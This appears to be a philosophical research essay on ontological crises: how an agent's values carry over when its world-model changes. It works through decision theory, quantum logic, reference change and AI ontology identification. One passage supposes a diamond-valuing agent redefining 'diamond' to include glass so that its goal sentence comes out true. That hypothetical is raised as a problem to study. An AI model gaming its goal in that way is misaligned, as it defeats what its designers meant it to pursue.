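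Suppose you valued Bob's singing at 10 and the landlord's at 0. You might have been glad that Bob was in a good mood, or that a tenant was getting some use out of the shower. The other tenant's singing may be worth nothing to you in the first case, but it is worth 10 in the second. Your old preferences fit both, much as de Blanc's agent could have wanted the end of the corridor or the cell three steps along. The two cases differ in the value they give to "a tenant is singing and it is not Bob", but you thought that proposition was impossible, so it had no desirability. If you had included a catch-all for unknown singers, it would have had one, but only as part of an average over everyone you had not thought of.

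## When a valued proposition turns out to be impossible or ill-formed

A discovery can also show that a valued proposition is false, impossible or ill-formed. Someone who hopes that a friend survived a shipwreck may learn that the friend died. Someone who hopes to square the circle with ruler and compass may learn that it is impossible. Someone who hopes that two distant stars will explode at exactly the same moment may learn from relativity that the hope has no definite content until one picks a frame of reference.

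Learning that a valued proposition is false usually causes the least trouble, because people can often say in advance how bad that would be. Learning that it is impossible or ill-formed is a bigger problem for the thesis that propositions dissolve ontological crises. In the cases of refinement, the old proposition survived, and its value could constrain the values of the new ones. A reader of *ontological crisis in humans* remarks that learning that something you value isn't real seems far harder than learning that it isn't fundamental, as people did with heat.

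### What elimination does to the algebra

Suppose a monk cares only about whether his soul is saved. He assigns a value of 10 to the proposition that his soul is saved and 0 to its negation, and he thinks prayer makes salvation more likely.

| | His soul is saved | His soul is not saved |
|---|---|---|
| He prays tonight | credence 0.3, desirability 10 | credence 0.2, desirability 0 |
| He does not pray | credence 0.1, desirability 10 | credence 0.4, desirability 0 |

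Given that he prays, his credence in salvation is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so praying has a desirability of 6. Not praying has a desirability of 2. (Some coin tosses that he doesn't care about would make the algebra atomless without changing these figures.)

The monk then becomes convinced that souls are impossible. Elimination identifies "my soul is saved" with the impossible proposition. Every proposition that entails it, such as "I pray and my soul is saved", becomes impossible too. Old propositions merge if they differ only in cases where his soul is saved, so "I pray" is now the same proposition as "I pray and my soul is not saved". Of the sixteen propositions that the table generates, four remain: the certain one, the impossible one, "I pray" and "I do not pray". The impossible proposition has no desirability, so the value of 10 disappears rather than falling to 0.

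The remaining propositions, which all entail "my soul is not saved", are still coherent because they already satisfied Bolker's axioms among themselves before the others were removed. If the monk doesn't change their values, they are all worth 0, and so are both of his options.

Elimination determines which propositions remain, but not how likely they are. If he conditionalised on "my soul is not saved", his credence that he will pray tonight would fall from 0.5 to 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. This would make sense if he had learned that his soul will be lost, since the lost are less likely to have prayed, but not if he had learned that there are no souls.

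The axioms do not quite require the monk to value praying at 0 either. "I pray" used to be worth 6, and "I pray and my soul is not saved" used to be worth 0. They are now one proposition, which can't keep both values. The usual rule for learning keeps the 0, because the 6 was an average that included salvation. But a monk who kept 6 for praying and 2 for not praying would also satisfy every axiom, and would go on praying as before.

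### Indifference without an error

Dai's robot crashed when its goal lost its meaning, but the monk who keeps the value of 0 still has a valid preference ranking, in which all possible propositions are equally good. Averaging holds because a disjunction of two equally good propositions is as good as either one. Impartiality holds because it only applies when some third proposition is better or worse, and there is none. A value measure V that is 0 everywhere, paired with any positive probability measure, represents this ranking, so we can no longer infer anything about his beliefs from his preferences.

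Even the loss does not show on the scale that gives the certain proposition a desirability of 0, because that proposition is worth 0 before and after. Praying goes from 2 to 0, and not praying from −2 to 0.

The monk will still do something tonight, but the theory doesn't determine what. He might pray out of habit. A machine in his position would follow whatever tie-breaking rule its programmers had chosen, possibly for convenience.

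A different monk could always imagine having no soul, also valued that at 0, and is now slowly losing his faith. If his credence that he has a soul is c, praying is worth 6c and not praying is worth 2c. Even at a credence of one in a million, praying is worth three times as much as not praying, so his behaviour stays the same as long as he has any credence left. When it reaches zero, both options are worth 0 and he has no basis for choosing between them.

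### A second value takes over

Few people care about only one thing. Suppose the monk also attaches a value of 0.01 to being rested tomorrow, whatever happens to his soul. His chance of being rested is 0.3 if he prays through the night and 0.9 if he doesn't.

| | Praying | Not praying |
|---|---|---|
| Before elimination | 6.003 | 2.009 |
| After elimination | 0.003 | 0.009 |

Sleep made no practical difference as long as salvation was possible. It now determines every choice he makes, because nothing else distinguishes his options. Multiplying all his remaining values by a thousand would leave his preferences unchanged, so he pursues sleep just as single-mindedly even though it used to be trivial. If he lost his faith gradually, he would stop praying when his credence c that he has a soul fell below 0.0015, where 6c + 0.003 equals 2c + 0.009.

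A reader of *ontological crisis in humans* describes a more extreme case, in which someone ranks God's displeasure above every other concern. If there is no God, the concerns this person had been ignoring are "the only thing you should care about". That may be right for a person whose lesser concerns are love and friendship. But nobody had a reason to check a value that never affected a choice, so in a machine the 0.01 could be a rounding error.

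### What the value of 0 referred to

The monk's value of 0 for "my soul is not saved" may be a poor guide to the value of a world without souls, because he was probably thinking of a lost soul when he assigned it. Suppose that, given that he was not saved, he had a credence of 0.99 that his soul was lost and 0.01 that he had no soul. Weighted by these credences, values of −0.1 for a lost soul and 9.9 for having no soul average 0, as do values of 0 for both. As with carbon-14, the average hardly limits the value of such an unlikely case, so it gives him little reason to assign 0 to a soulless world.

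He may also have thought that every person must have a soul. In that case, "saved" and "lost" covered every possibility, and the discovery rules out both. Their disjunction was the certain proposition, so the certain and impossible propositions become the same, which leaves him nothing to believe or want. An agent can still have beliefs and desires after such a discovery only if it gains new possibilities at the same time.

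### Discoveries that rule out old states

Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, study changes in which an agent gains new possibilities and loses old ones at the same time. Their scientific example is the Michelson–Morley experiment. Physicists had supposed that a substance called aether filled empty space, and expected the measured speed of light to vary with the Earth's motion through it. The experiment found no such variation, which ruled out states they had considered possible and helped lead to a theory with states they had not considered.

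The model has a finite set of actions and a finite set of consequences. A conceivable state specifies which consequence each action would have. In the simplest example, an injured athlete is deciding whether to take a painkiller. He thinks that it gives him an even chance of competing next month and that otherwise he will compete next year. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive, so taking it rules out competing next month and might end his career.

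| If he takes the drug | If he abstains | Probability before | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| competes next month | competes next year | 0.5 | ruled out |
| competes next year | competes next year | 0.5 | possible |
| never competes again | competes next year | not conceived | possible |

Suppose competing next month is worth 10 and competing next year is worth 4. Before the discovery, taking the drug was worth 7 and abstaining was worth 4. After the discovery, taking the drug lets him compete next year at best, so abstaining is better no matter what probabilities he assigns to the two remaining states.

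Karni and colleagues require that a discovery not change an agent's preference between acts that differ only in states possible both before and after it. Given this condition and the usual expected-utility axioms, they prove that the surviving states keep their old probability ratios, as in Karni and Vierø's original rule, and that the old consequences keep their utilities. A preference can still reverse, as the athlete's does, if the agent preferred an act because of what it would yield in states that the discovery ruled out.

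The athlete adapts easily because he still cares about competing next year. The monk has more difficulty. In this model, a discovery can add consequences but never remove them, so "saved" would keep its utility of 10 even though no possible state leads to it. The monk would also have to rank imaginary acts that bring salvation, which would violate austerity. One axiom rules out indifference between all acts, but he can satisfy it by preferring an imaginary act that saves him to one that does not, while remaining indifferent between praying and sleeping. And if the discovery adds a consequence such as "I live and die without a soul", the theorem does not determine its utility.

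Keeping the old utility is useful if the agent later changes its mind. Karni and colleagues allow states that once seemed impossible to become possible, as when people learned that mosquitoes carry malaria. If a monk regained his faith and had kept his old utility, salvation would still be worth 10 to him. Bolker's axioms would let him assign it any value, because the ranking on the smaller algebra doesn't preserve the old one.

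They also consider an agent that makes the change in two steps, first adding the new states and later ruling out old ones. The final probabilities can be the same, but the athlete might take the drug in between, while he still thinks he might compete next month. The model also doesn't determine which states a discovery rules out. Many people took genetics to refute Lamarck's idea that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life, yet Lysenko revived it in the Soviet Union, which damaged harvests.

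### No axiom selects a successor

LessWrong's wiki entry *ontological crisis* describes a believer who has lost their faith and must reconstruct their preferences for a new view of the world. The monk could now value psychological continuity, the persistence of a person's memories, character and plans, which preserves part of what people hoped for from an immortal soul. He could also value moral improvement, which he might have seen as the point of salvation. The table assumes that more sleep slightly improves his chances of living another twenty years with his memories and character intact, and that prayer makes him somewhat more likely to become a kinder person.

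| What he values at 10 | Praying | Not praying | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | neither |
| continuity for twenty years | 0.50 × 10 = 5 | 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 | not praying |
| becoming kinder | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | praying |

All three rankings satisfy the axioms. We could divide the new algebra into any finite number of possible cases, give each any value we liked, and extend these values to all other propositions by averaging, and the resulting ranking would always be coherent. Bolker's axioms can't favour continuity over kindness because they refer only to how propositions are related by logic and preference, not to what the propositions are about.

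The monk's old ranking is of little help. He may have been indifferent between continuing and not continuing if he wouldn't be saved either way, which suggests that he never valued continuity for its own sake. But if he was comparing two ways of losing his soul, we can infer little from his indifference about what he would want if he had no soul to lose.

### Indifference, a substitute or a rule

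Dai takes indifference more seriously than most writers on the subject. In *ontological crisis in humans*, he says that nihilism often gets "short changed" and that there may be no solution. He argues that evolution was not a farsighted designer and that we may be able to do no better than the robot that collected coins. A reader replied that the problem seems to have too many solutions, because so little constrains how old values are translated into a new model.

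The monk's case supports the reader on the formal point. But Dai also observes that many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept a translation only if it followed from some principle. There can be many coherent translations even if none follows from a principle, and a person who insisted on a principle could then end up with none.

Arbital answers the nihilist with the same appeal to intuition that it makes about heat, saying that it does not seem very sensible to end up with a utility function that is "zero everywhere". This is a fair reason for the monk to look for a successor, since he is presumably unhappy about his indifference, but it would not persuade someone who had made peace with being indifferent.

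The substitute that most resembles the lost thing is not always the best one, as an example from Arbital shows. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and adopted the explicit theory that caloric was what made warmth good. When they learned that no such fluid existed, the closest thing to it might be electricity, but it would be odd to start valuing electricity. They would do better to go back to the liking for warmth they had before they formed the theory. Arbital recommends the same to someone who believed that goodness was whatever God commands. They could mourn, look for the nearest thing to a God, or return to the feelings that led to the theory, and the last seems the most attractive.

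For the monk, this means asking what he cared about before anyone taught him about souls. If he was afraid of dying, he could naturally value continuity instead, or kindness if he wanted to be good. The advice is sensible, but it assumes that he had earlier concerns and can still recognise them. An agent that started with the goal of saving its soul has no earlier concern to go back to. Arbital gives the example of aliens whose whole sense of right and wrong is obedience to an all-knowing Hive Queen. If they discovered that she was not all-knowing, they could only adapt their old value, perhaps by obeying queens who know a lot.

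Going back can also discard too much. Arbital points out that people may have reached some of their best moral convictions through factual mistakes, such as the belief that God created all souls equal, which helped to inspire opposition to slavery. A monk who rejected everything he had inferred from the existence of souls might reject human equality along with salvation.

A rule fixed in advance would spare the agent from choosing in the middle of a crisis. The monk could have decided years ago that if there were no souls, he would value continuity at 10. He would then already have a value for "there are no souls and I continue", so discovering that there are no souls would be ordinary learning. Such a rule only works for discoveries the agent can describe beforehand.

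A more general rule could cover discoveries that nobody foresaw. De Blanc's procedure is one, though it ignores what the agent wants. Arbital suggests asking what you would have grown up valuing if you had always known the truth. It also lists several rules a machine might use to work out what a person would want with better information. The machine could keep the person's explicit moral theories unless this involved an enormous stretch, distrust those that rest on fragile reasoning, or rely only on the feelings that came before any theory. Arbital describes each rule as internally consistent and doesn't choose among them. The person could review the results and veto them, but ancient Greeks might have vetoed a future in which people cared little for a glorious death in battle.

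Adopting a general rule therefore replaces the choice of a successor with a choice of rule. This helps somewhat, because people can test a rule on familiar cases such as caloric before they need it. But the rule must be added to the theory of preference, and an agent with a utility function on states could adopt the same one.

### Claims with no counterpart in quantum theory

Quantum mechanics gives the best example of a claim that loses its definite content. In classical mechanics, a particle has a position and a momentum (mass times velocity) at every moment, so "the particle is in this box and its momentum is in this range" is an ordinary proposition.

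The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Logic and Probability Theory* explains that quantum theory represents the possible states of a system by vectors of length 1 in a Hilbert space, a kind of vector space that usually has infinitely many dimensions. The proposition that a quantity has a value in a certain range corresponds to a closed subspace, which is like a line or plane through the origin. Its negation corresponds to all the vectors perpendicular to that subspace. Propositions about quantities that one can measure together form a Boolean algebra, but one cannot measure position and momentum together.

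In 1932, John von Neumann defined "and" and "or" only for propositions that can be tested together, so under his definitions the claim about the box and the momentum is not a proposition of the theory. In 1936, he and Garrett Birkhoff extended the definitions to all propositions. In their version, "A and B" corresponds to the vectors in both subspaces, and "A or B" to the smallest closed subspace containing both.

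The extension allows a proposition to be possible even when both of the cases we would divide it into are impossible. In quantum theory, a particle that is certain to be in the box has some chance of showing a momentum inside any given range and some chance of showing one outside it. No state makes it certain both that the particle is in the box and that its momentum is in the range, so that conjunction is impossible, and so is the conjunction of "in the box" with "momentum outside the range". In a Boolean algebra, "in the box" would be the disjunction of these two conjunctions and therefore impossible as well. It is possible in quantum theory because the distributive law, which lets us divide a proposition into cases like this, does not hold.

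Suppose an agent valued a slow particle in the box at 10 and a fast one in the box at 0, and thought them equally likely, so it valued "the particle is in the box" at 5. After the change, "the particle is in the box" is still possible, but the slow and fast cases are both impossible and have no desirability. The agent could keep the value of 5, but that value was an average of two cases that are impossible under the new theory. Neither refinement nor elimination can produce this result, since both preserve "and", "or" and "not".

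The agent's options depend partly on how it interprets quantum theory. On an operational reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with realist ones, propositions are about measurement results. On this reading, the agent could value finding the particle in the box and then measuring a low momentum. Such sequences of results form a Boolean algebra. But reversing the order of the measurements changes the probabilities, and the classical value gives no reason to prefer either order.

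A realist could keep classical logic by treating every set of quantum states as a real property, while refusing to assign probabilities to most of these properties. This doesn't suit Bolker's theory, which requires a probability for every proposition that has a value. The philosopher Hilary Putnam concluded, more radically, that the distributive law is not valid and that logic is as empirical as geometry.

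For de Blanc's heating agent, the difficulty is mostly theoretical. Its goal combines position with momentum, because it concerns the movement of the atoms in a particular region. But if we locate a nitrogen molecule to within a millimetre, the uncertainty principle requires an uncertainty in its velocity of only about a millionth of a metre per second, while molecules in warm air typically move at several hundred metres per second. Many approximate versions of the old goal would therefore give the same result for every room the agent could heat. The difficulty would be more than theoretical for an agent that wanted a particle to be exactly at rest at an exact point.

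### The search for a noncommutative logic of decision

At a 1998 symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker asked, "is there a noncommutative logic of decision?" Operations are noncommutative when their order matters, as it does for measurements of position and momentum. He said that one of his aims in the 1960s had been to prove theorems in this setting. He also noted that the expected value of a measurable quantity still averages when subspaces replace sets. If A and B correspond to perpendicular subspaces, V and P still add, so V/P for "A or B" lies between V/P for A and V/P for B. In *An Existence Theorem for the Logic of Decision* (2000), Bolker raised further questions about what the mathematics of his theorem means for decision theory.

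A theory of desirability for quantum propositions would help the case for defining utility on propositions, because it would have no underlying classical state space, not even one reconstructed from the propositions. Stone's construction recovers states from a Boolean algebra by marking every proposition true or false. Gleason's 1957 theorem implies that this is impossible for quantum propositions if the Hilbert space has more than two dimensions, because no probability measure on them takes only the values 0 and 1.

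Most later work has generalised Savage's decision theory instead of Jeffrey's. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky, in *Non-Classical Expected Utility Theory*, replace the Boolean algebra of events with a more general structure in which the distributive law can fail. They doubt that decision theory needs the distributive law much outside some proofs. An act in their theory is a bet on one measurement. It assigns a payoff, already in units of utility, to each possible result, and the agent averages the payoffs, weighted by its probabilities. Value thus belongs to the payoffs, and the quantum propositions only determine which payoff the agent receives. The agent that liked slow particles in the box could not express this preference as a single bet, because no single measurement settles both whether a particle is slow and whether it is in the box.

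In *Dynamic consistency of expected utility under non-classical (quantum) uncertainty*, Danilov, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Vergopoulos (2017) show that an agent's choices remain consistent as it learns if and only if it revises its beliefs by the standard quantum rule for measurements, which takes the place of conditionalisation. The rule covers learning within one set of quantum propositions, but not the move from classical propositions to quantum ones.

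In *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (2025), an agent accepts or rejects options, which are measurements in the quantum case. In this line of research, a gamble is "desirable" if the agent prefers it to the status quo, which is not what Jeffrey meant by the word. None of these theories assigns desirabilities to quantum propositions themselves, so Bolker's question seems to remain open as he asked it.

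An agent in a quantum world can avoid the question by restricting what it cares about. *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009), by the philosopher David Wallace, describes quantum decision problems in which the events form a complete Boolean algebra of subspaces. In the simplest version, one picks a set of mutually perpendicular subspaces, each representing a large-scale condition of the world, and combines them with "or". Propositions about position alone also form a complete, atomless Boolean algebra, as Bolker's theorem requires, and so do propositions about momentum alone. An agent that used to value exact combinations of position and momentum could adopt either algebra and have coherent preferences, but it would have to choose which of the two to keep caring about.

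## Whether the problem moves to what the propositions mean

When we divided warmth into two kinds, we assumed that "the room is warm" was the same proposition before and after the change. A skeptic of the propositional approach can object that this assumption hides the difficulty. Suppose the diamond machine gives "there are diamonds" a desirability of 10 and then discovers that atoms have nuclei. It can copy the words and the number into its new algebra. But if it can grow a stone of either carbon-12 or carbon-14, it needs to know whether the carbon-14 stone would make the proposition true, and it can't determine that from the words and the number.

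According to this relocation objection, using propositions only moves the crisis. The agent no longer has to decide what utility to give a new state, but it has to decide which new facts make an old proposition true. AI researchers study this question as ontology identification. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) reports that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the task as giving an agent preferences that lead it to pursue the same facts in the external world even as its representation of the world changes. This task arises just as much for an agent that values propositions as for one with a utility function on states. Kosoy's question about the language in which an agent constructs its propositions also supports this objection.

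Bolker's axioms don't help here, just as they didn't help the monk. The strength of the objection depends on what a proposition is.

### Sets of worlds

Suppose a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Then "there are diamonds" already had a truth value in worlds with carbon-14 stones before the machine learned about nuclei, so new physics cannot change what the machine values. But something has to determine which worlds belong to the set, and these worlds are complete descriptions of how things might be, so they again make up a state space. The theorist now needs that space to define the propositions, whereas Stone's construction only recovered it from them.

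This account also has trouble with people who think of one thing in two ways. The ancient Greeks called Venus Hesperus when it appeared in the evening and Phosphorus when it appeared in the morning. Someone who did not know that these were the same planet could have a credence of 0.9 that Hesperus is a god and 0.3 that Phosphorus is one. If a name refers to the same object in every possible world, as the philosopher Saul Kripke argued, the two claims are true in the same worlds. On this account they are then one proposition, which cannot have two credences or two desirabilities.

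A theorist can represent this person by adding worlds in which the evening object and the morning object are different bodies. Venus could not have been two planets, so the theorist has to rely on the person's way of thinking to draw up these worlds. The added worlds also cause a problem when the person learns that the two objects are the same. Suppose a worshipper valued honouring Hesperus alone at 10, honouring Phosphorus, the god of a rival cult, alone at −10, and honouring both at 0. After the worshipper learns that they are the same god, the only way to honour either is to honour both, which is worth 0. But that value was a compromise between two gods, so it is a poor guide to how to treat a single god.

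A footnote in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* raises a related problem about the singer in the shower. It is hard to say whether "a tenant is singing", as you understood it before you thought of a second tenant, was already true in worlds where the second tenant sings. Mahtani adds that defenders of reverse Bayesianism should not claim that every growth in awareness produces an entirely new set of propositions, since their rule would then have nothing to apply to. Similarly, no desirability could carry over if every change of ontology replaced all the propositions.

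### Sentences and roles

If a proposition is a sentence, the machine can check whether it has stayed the same by comparing strings of letters. Logical induction works with sentences in this way. But a sentence can stay the same while the conditions that would make it true change. *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017) discusses the historian Thomas Kuhn's claim that this happens in scientific revolutions. In one of Kuhn's examples, people called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moved, because a fixed position was part of what they meant by "earth".

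An agent that only wanted the sentence "there are diamonds" to be true could also achieve this by redefining "diamond" to include glass. Requiring the sentence to keep its present meaning would rule this out, but the agent would then have to preserve that meaning, and keeping the same words wouldn't help it do so.

A proposition might instead be a role in the agent's thinking. The role of "there are diamonds" would include the evidence that leads the agent to believe it, the conclusions the agent draws from it and the actions it supports. David Lewis developed an account of this kind for scientific terms. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, he defines the terms that a new theory introduces using older terms that we already understand, even if we cannot analyse them. A theoretical term then names whatever does what the theory describes.

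This gives the machine something to look for after its physics changes. If carbon is whatever forms four bonds and burns to give a certain gas, both carbon-12 and carbon-14 qualify. But the machine's old theory also described atoms as indivisible, and if that is part of the role, nothing in the new physics fills it, so no diamonds ever existed.

In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) asks what determines which assumptions belong to a term's definition, using belief as his example. Connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units, challenges the assumption that beliefs have a certain internal causal structure. If that assumption is part of the definition of "belief", connectionism implies that there are no beliefs. If it is not, people have beliefs and were merely wrong about how they work. The philosopher Stephen Stich and two colleagues argued that there would be no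 beliefs without the structure, but Stich later became more cautious. For an agent that wants people to have true beliefs, the definition determines whether the proposition it values becomes impossible or survives with a small correction.

### One word for two quantities

The word "mass" creates the same kind of difficulty in a real change of theory. In Newton's physics, a body's mass is the same for every observer, and its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In special relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Proper mass is the same for every observer, but momentum is relativistic mass times velocity. Relativistic mass equals proper mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light, so it grows with speed.

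The philosopher Hartry Field discussed such cases in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, the Newtonians' word "mass" partially referred to both quantities without determinately referring to either.

Suppose an agent valued mass at 10 per kilogram while it believed Newton's theory. It has a one-kilogram ball and three options.

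| Option | Value if "mass" meant proper mass | Value if "mass" meant relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the ball at rest | 10 | 10 |
| Add a tenth of a kilogram, also at rest | 11 | 11 |
| Accelerate the ball to 60 per cent of the speed of light | 10 | 12.5 |

Adding matter is better than doing nothing on both readings, but better than accelerating the ball on only one. If the old word partially referred to both quantities, the agent could treat both readings as permissible and follow them where they agree. It would then have no ranking between adding matter and accelerating the ball.

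The agent could apply the averaging equation to the two kinds of warmth, but it can't yet do so with the two kinds of mass. The old proposition "the mass exceeds 1.2 kilograms" could be about proper mass or relativistic mass. Any ball whose proper mass exceeds 1.2 kilograms also has a relativistic mass above 1.2 kilograms, so these are not separate ways for the old proposition to be true. The agent has to decide which one the old proposition meant before it can use the equation to relate that proposition's value to anything else.

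Choosing proper mass would not settle everything either. Suppose two one-kilogram balls fly in opposite directions at 60 per cent of the speed of light inside a box of negligible mass. Their proper masses add up to 2 kilograms, but the proper mass of the box with its contents is 2.5 kilograms, because it includes the balls' kinetic energy. In Newton's physics, the mass of a whole always equals the sum of the masses of its parts, so an agent with Newtonian beliefs had no reason to specify which of the two it cared about.

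### How crowded the alternatives are

Norton thinks that whether a term keeps its referent depends on how close together the possible referents lie. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 49, 51 or 52 grams, we conclude that it holds ten coins, since it cannot hold 10.2. When the possible referents are far apart like this, a term can keep its referent even if people make considerable mistakes in describing it. When they are close together, as mathematical functions are, the slightest change in a description picks out something else. Norton argues that Newton's and Einstein's theories both refer to the actual mass of the moon, because at low speeds they assign it the same value and use it in the same laws, apart from barely measurable errors.

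This is a good answer to Kuhn, who held that the two theories refer to different things. It is less successful against Field, because relativity contains two candidates for what the Newtonians' word referred to. At the speed of the moon in its orbit, the candidates differ by about six parts in a trillion, so nothing in the Newtonians' use of the word could have favoured one over the other. So small a difference matters little to an agent that handles only slow objects. But a new theory often lets people produce cases in which the candidates differ greatly, as when physicists learned enough to build accelerators that bring particles close to the speed of light.

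Temperature, which de Blanc's heating agent cared about, survives the change of theory better. Norton points out that the common definition of temperature as the average energy of molecular motion is correct only in special cases and cannot apply to heat radiation. He prefers a definition from statistical physics, in which a system at temperature T is in a given state of energy E with a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is a constant. Two systems can remain in equilibrium with each other only if they have the same T. This definition holds in both classical and quantum physics.

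A heating agent that meant this by "temperature" could adopt quantum mechanics and keep its goal in either formalism, but an agent that meant the average motion of classical atoms would at least need to translate its goal first.

### Pointing at a sample

Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the causal theory of reference, in which a term's reference depends less on anyone's description. A speaker introduces the term by pointing to a sample, and from then on it refers to whatever has the same underlying nature, even if everybody's theory of that nature is wrong. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagines a Twin Earth with a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical composition, which he calls XYZ. On his account, "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Kuukkanen (2010), in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, notes that philosophers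 often take this theory to solve the problem of terms changing referents when theories change.

An agent could value things in the same way. The diamond machine's designers might show it a stone and tell it to make more of whatever this is, leaving scientists to find out later what the stone is. But a single sample belongs to many kinds, which Norton calls the "qua" problem. If I point at a cat and say "cat", I might be naming cats, furry things or four-legged things. Similarly, pointing at a hot oven does not pick out temperature. The speaker has to add a description to fix the reference.

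The machine's sample has this problem too. Natural diamond is about 99 per cent carbon-12 and 1 per cent carbon-13, so the sample doesn't settle whether a stone of pure carbon-14 is more of the same. The designers could add "the same chemical element". But nineteenth-century chemists characterised elements by both atomic weight and chemical behaviour, and did not know that atoms with the same behaviour could have different weights. If they had built the machine, their description would have left it unclear whether carbon-14 counted.

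Settling what a word refers to may also fail to preserve what someone cared about. Suppose you value water because it quenches thirst, and discover that half the lakes on Earth contain XYZ instead of H2O. On the causal theory, there is no water in those lakes, but if XYZ quenches thirst equally well, you have no reason to stop drinking from them. The theory also requires a sample to point at, and the monk who hoped to save his soul never had one.

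Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, gives another reason to expect some continuity. He defends a theorem about an old theory and a successor that both succeed in the same domain. According to the theorem, under natural conditions, the old theory contains terms that were responsible for its success and that correspond, in that domain, to terms of the new one. He applies it to classical mass and to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things released. The theorem is encouraging for an agent that values something its old theory needed for successful predictions. It is little help to the monk, whose predictions about the world presumably did not depend on souls. It also does not cover cases outside the shared domain, such as the very fast ball.

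### Decision theories that start from language

Some decision theorists make the agent's language part of the theory. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) point out in *Constructive Decision Theory* that most interesting decisions do not come with a list of states. People choose between things such as buying 100 shares of IBM and leaving the money in the bank. The theory therefore starts with a finite set of basic choices and a finite set of tests, which are yes-or-no questions in the agent's language. The agent can combine these into choices of the form "if t, then a, else b", where t is a test and a and b are choices.

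The main axiom is called cancellation. Suppose you have four plans to choose from: always take an umbrella, always take a sunhat, take the umbrella if it rains and the sunhat otherwise, or do the reverse. The first two plans together provide one umbrella and one sunhat in any weather, and so do the last two. If matching the item to the weather is at least as good to you as always taking the umbrella, the axiom requires that always taking the sunhat be at least as good to you as mismatching item and weather. The axiom applies the same rule to longer lists of choices. Blume and colleagues prove that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if it satisfies cancellation and can compare all its choices. The theorist constructs the states and outcomes, as well as the probabilities and utilities, from the agent's preferences and language.

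Because choices are pieces of language, an agent can respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation was preferred by 18 per cent of participants when the experimenters described how many patients out of 100 would survive, and by 44 per cent when they described how many would die. In the theory, "90 live" and "10 die" are separate tests, which the agent treats as equivalent only if it accepts an axiom that connects them. The agent's theory of the world is the set of such axioms.

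This makes the relocation objection precise. Suppose the diamond machine adds the test "the nuclei have eight neutrons", which is true of carbon-14. It must then decide whether to accept the axiom that stones made of such atoms are diamonds. The representation theorem applies whether or not it accepts the axiom.

The approach also suggests how some preferences could survive a change of language. In another example, one investor judges Google's stock by its price relative to earnings and another by astrology. Neither understands the other's tests, but they can still trade because both have the choices "buy 100 shares" and "sell 100 shares". Similarly, an investor who gave up astrology could keep a preference for buying, but they would have lost their reason for it, and the theory doesn't require them to find another.

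In *Language-based Decisions* (2021), Bjorndahl and Halpern also use the same language to describe the choices. An act has the form do(φ), which means making the sentence φ true. A policymaker might compare raising the minimum wage to $15 with doing nothing. The sentence "the minimum wage is $15" leaves open whether businesses close or workers lose their jobs, so the agent needs a selection function, which picks the state that the act would bring about. Philosophers use the same device to interpret claims about what would have happened if things had been different.

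The theorist can infer the selection function from preferences. Suppose the diamond machine's language already distinguishes carbon-12 from carbon-14. If the machine is indifferent between "make a diamond" and "make a carbon-12 diamond", but not between these and "make a carbon-14 diamond", it takes the general instruction to mean carbon-12. Two agents could agree on every probability and utility and still choose differently because their selection functions differ.

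Neither theory explains how an agent should move to a new language. Blume and colleagues cover agents who learn the results of tests or form new preferences between choices, but they leave learning about new notions to future research. Bjorndahl and Halpern also assume a fixed language with finitely many basic sentences. In the proof of their theorem, the theorist may choose any probabilities that give every complete description some chance of being true, and then adjust the utilities to fit. The agent's preferences therefore don't determine its credences or its utilities separately, which leaves little to carry over to a new language.

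*Sequential Language-based Decisions* (2023), a later extension by Bjorndahl and Halpern, adds plans with several steps, such as walking to a café and, if it is open, calling a friend. The language is still fixed, and their version of cancellation implies that the agent treats logically equivalent sentences alike. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) also discusses games in which a player's utility depends directly on the language, which makes it possible to model surprise. A player with such a utility function would need a translation even more than the diamond machine does.

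### Finding the old goal in a new model

Yudkowsky and other AI researchers treat the problem as one of design. Programmers can revise a simple system's goals by hand whenever they change its model. Pärnpuu explains that this stops working when a system makes discoveries that its programmers could not predict. He argues that ontology identification is several problems that need different solutions. Some come from a finer level of detail, as when subatomic particles replace atoms. Others come from a change of context. For example, a pointing finger may be neutral in one culture and very insulting in another. A goal may also have no object, as when someone asks a machine to find a sister who does not exist.

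Arbital's advice on rescuing a utility function is to value the parts as you valued the whole, which applies only after someone has worked out what the whole consisted of. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this task the pointers problem. People care about many things that they represent in their own models but do not observe directly, such as whether a distant friend is happy. Statisticians call these latent variables. A machine meant to serve people's values has to find what corresponds to these variables in its own model, which may be very different. Demski's clarifications of the problem include the example of someone who believes in ghosts, which correspond to nothing in the machine's model.

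In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that a translation must exist under certain conditions. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that its value can be worked out from his.

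She has this guarantee exactly when her variable satisfies two conditions. The first, mediation, is that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the variable's value. The second, redundancy, is that we can work out that value from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent.

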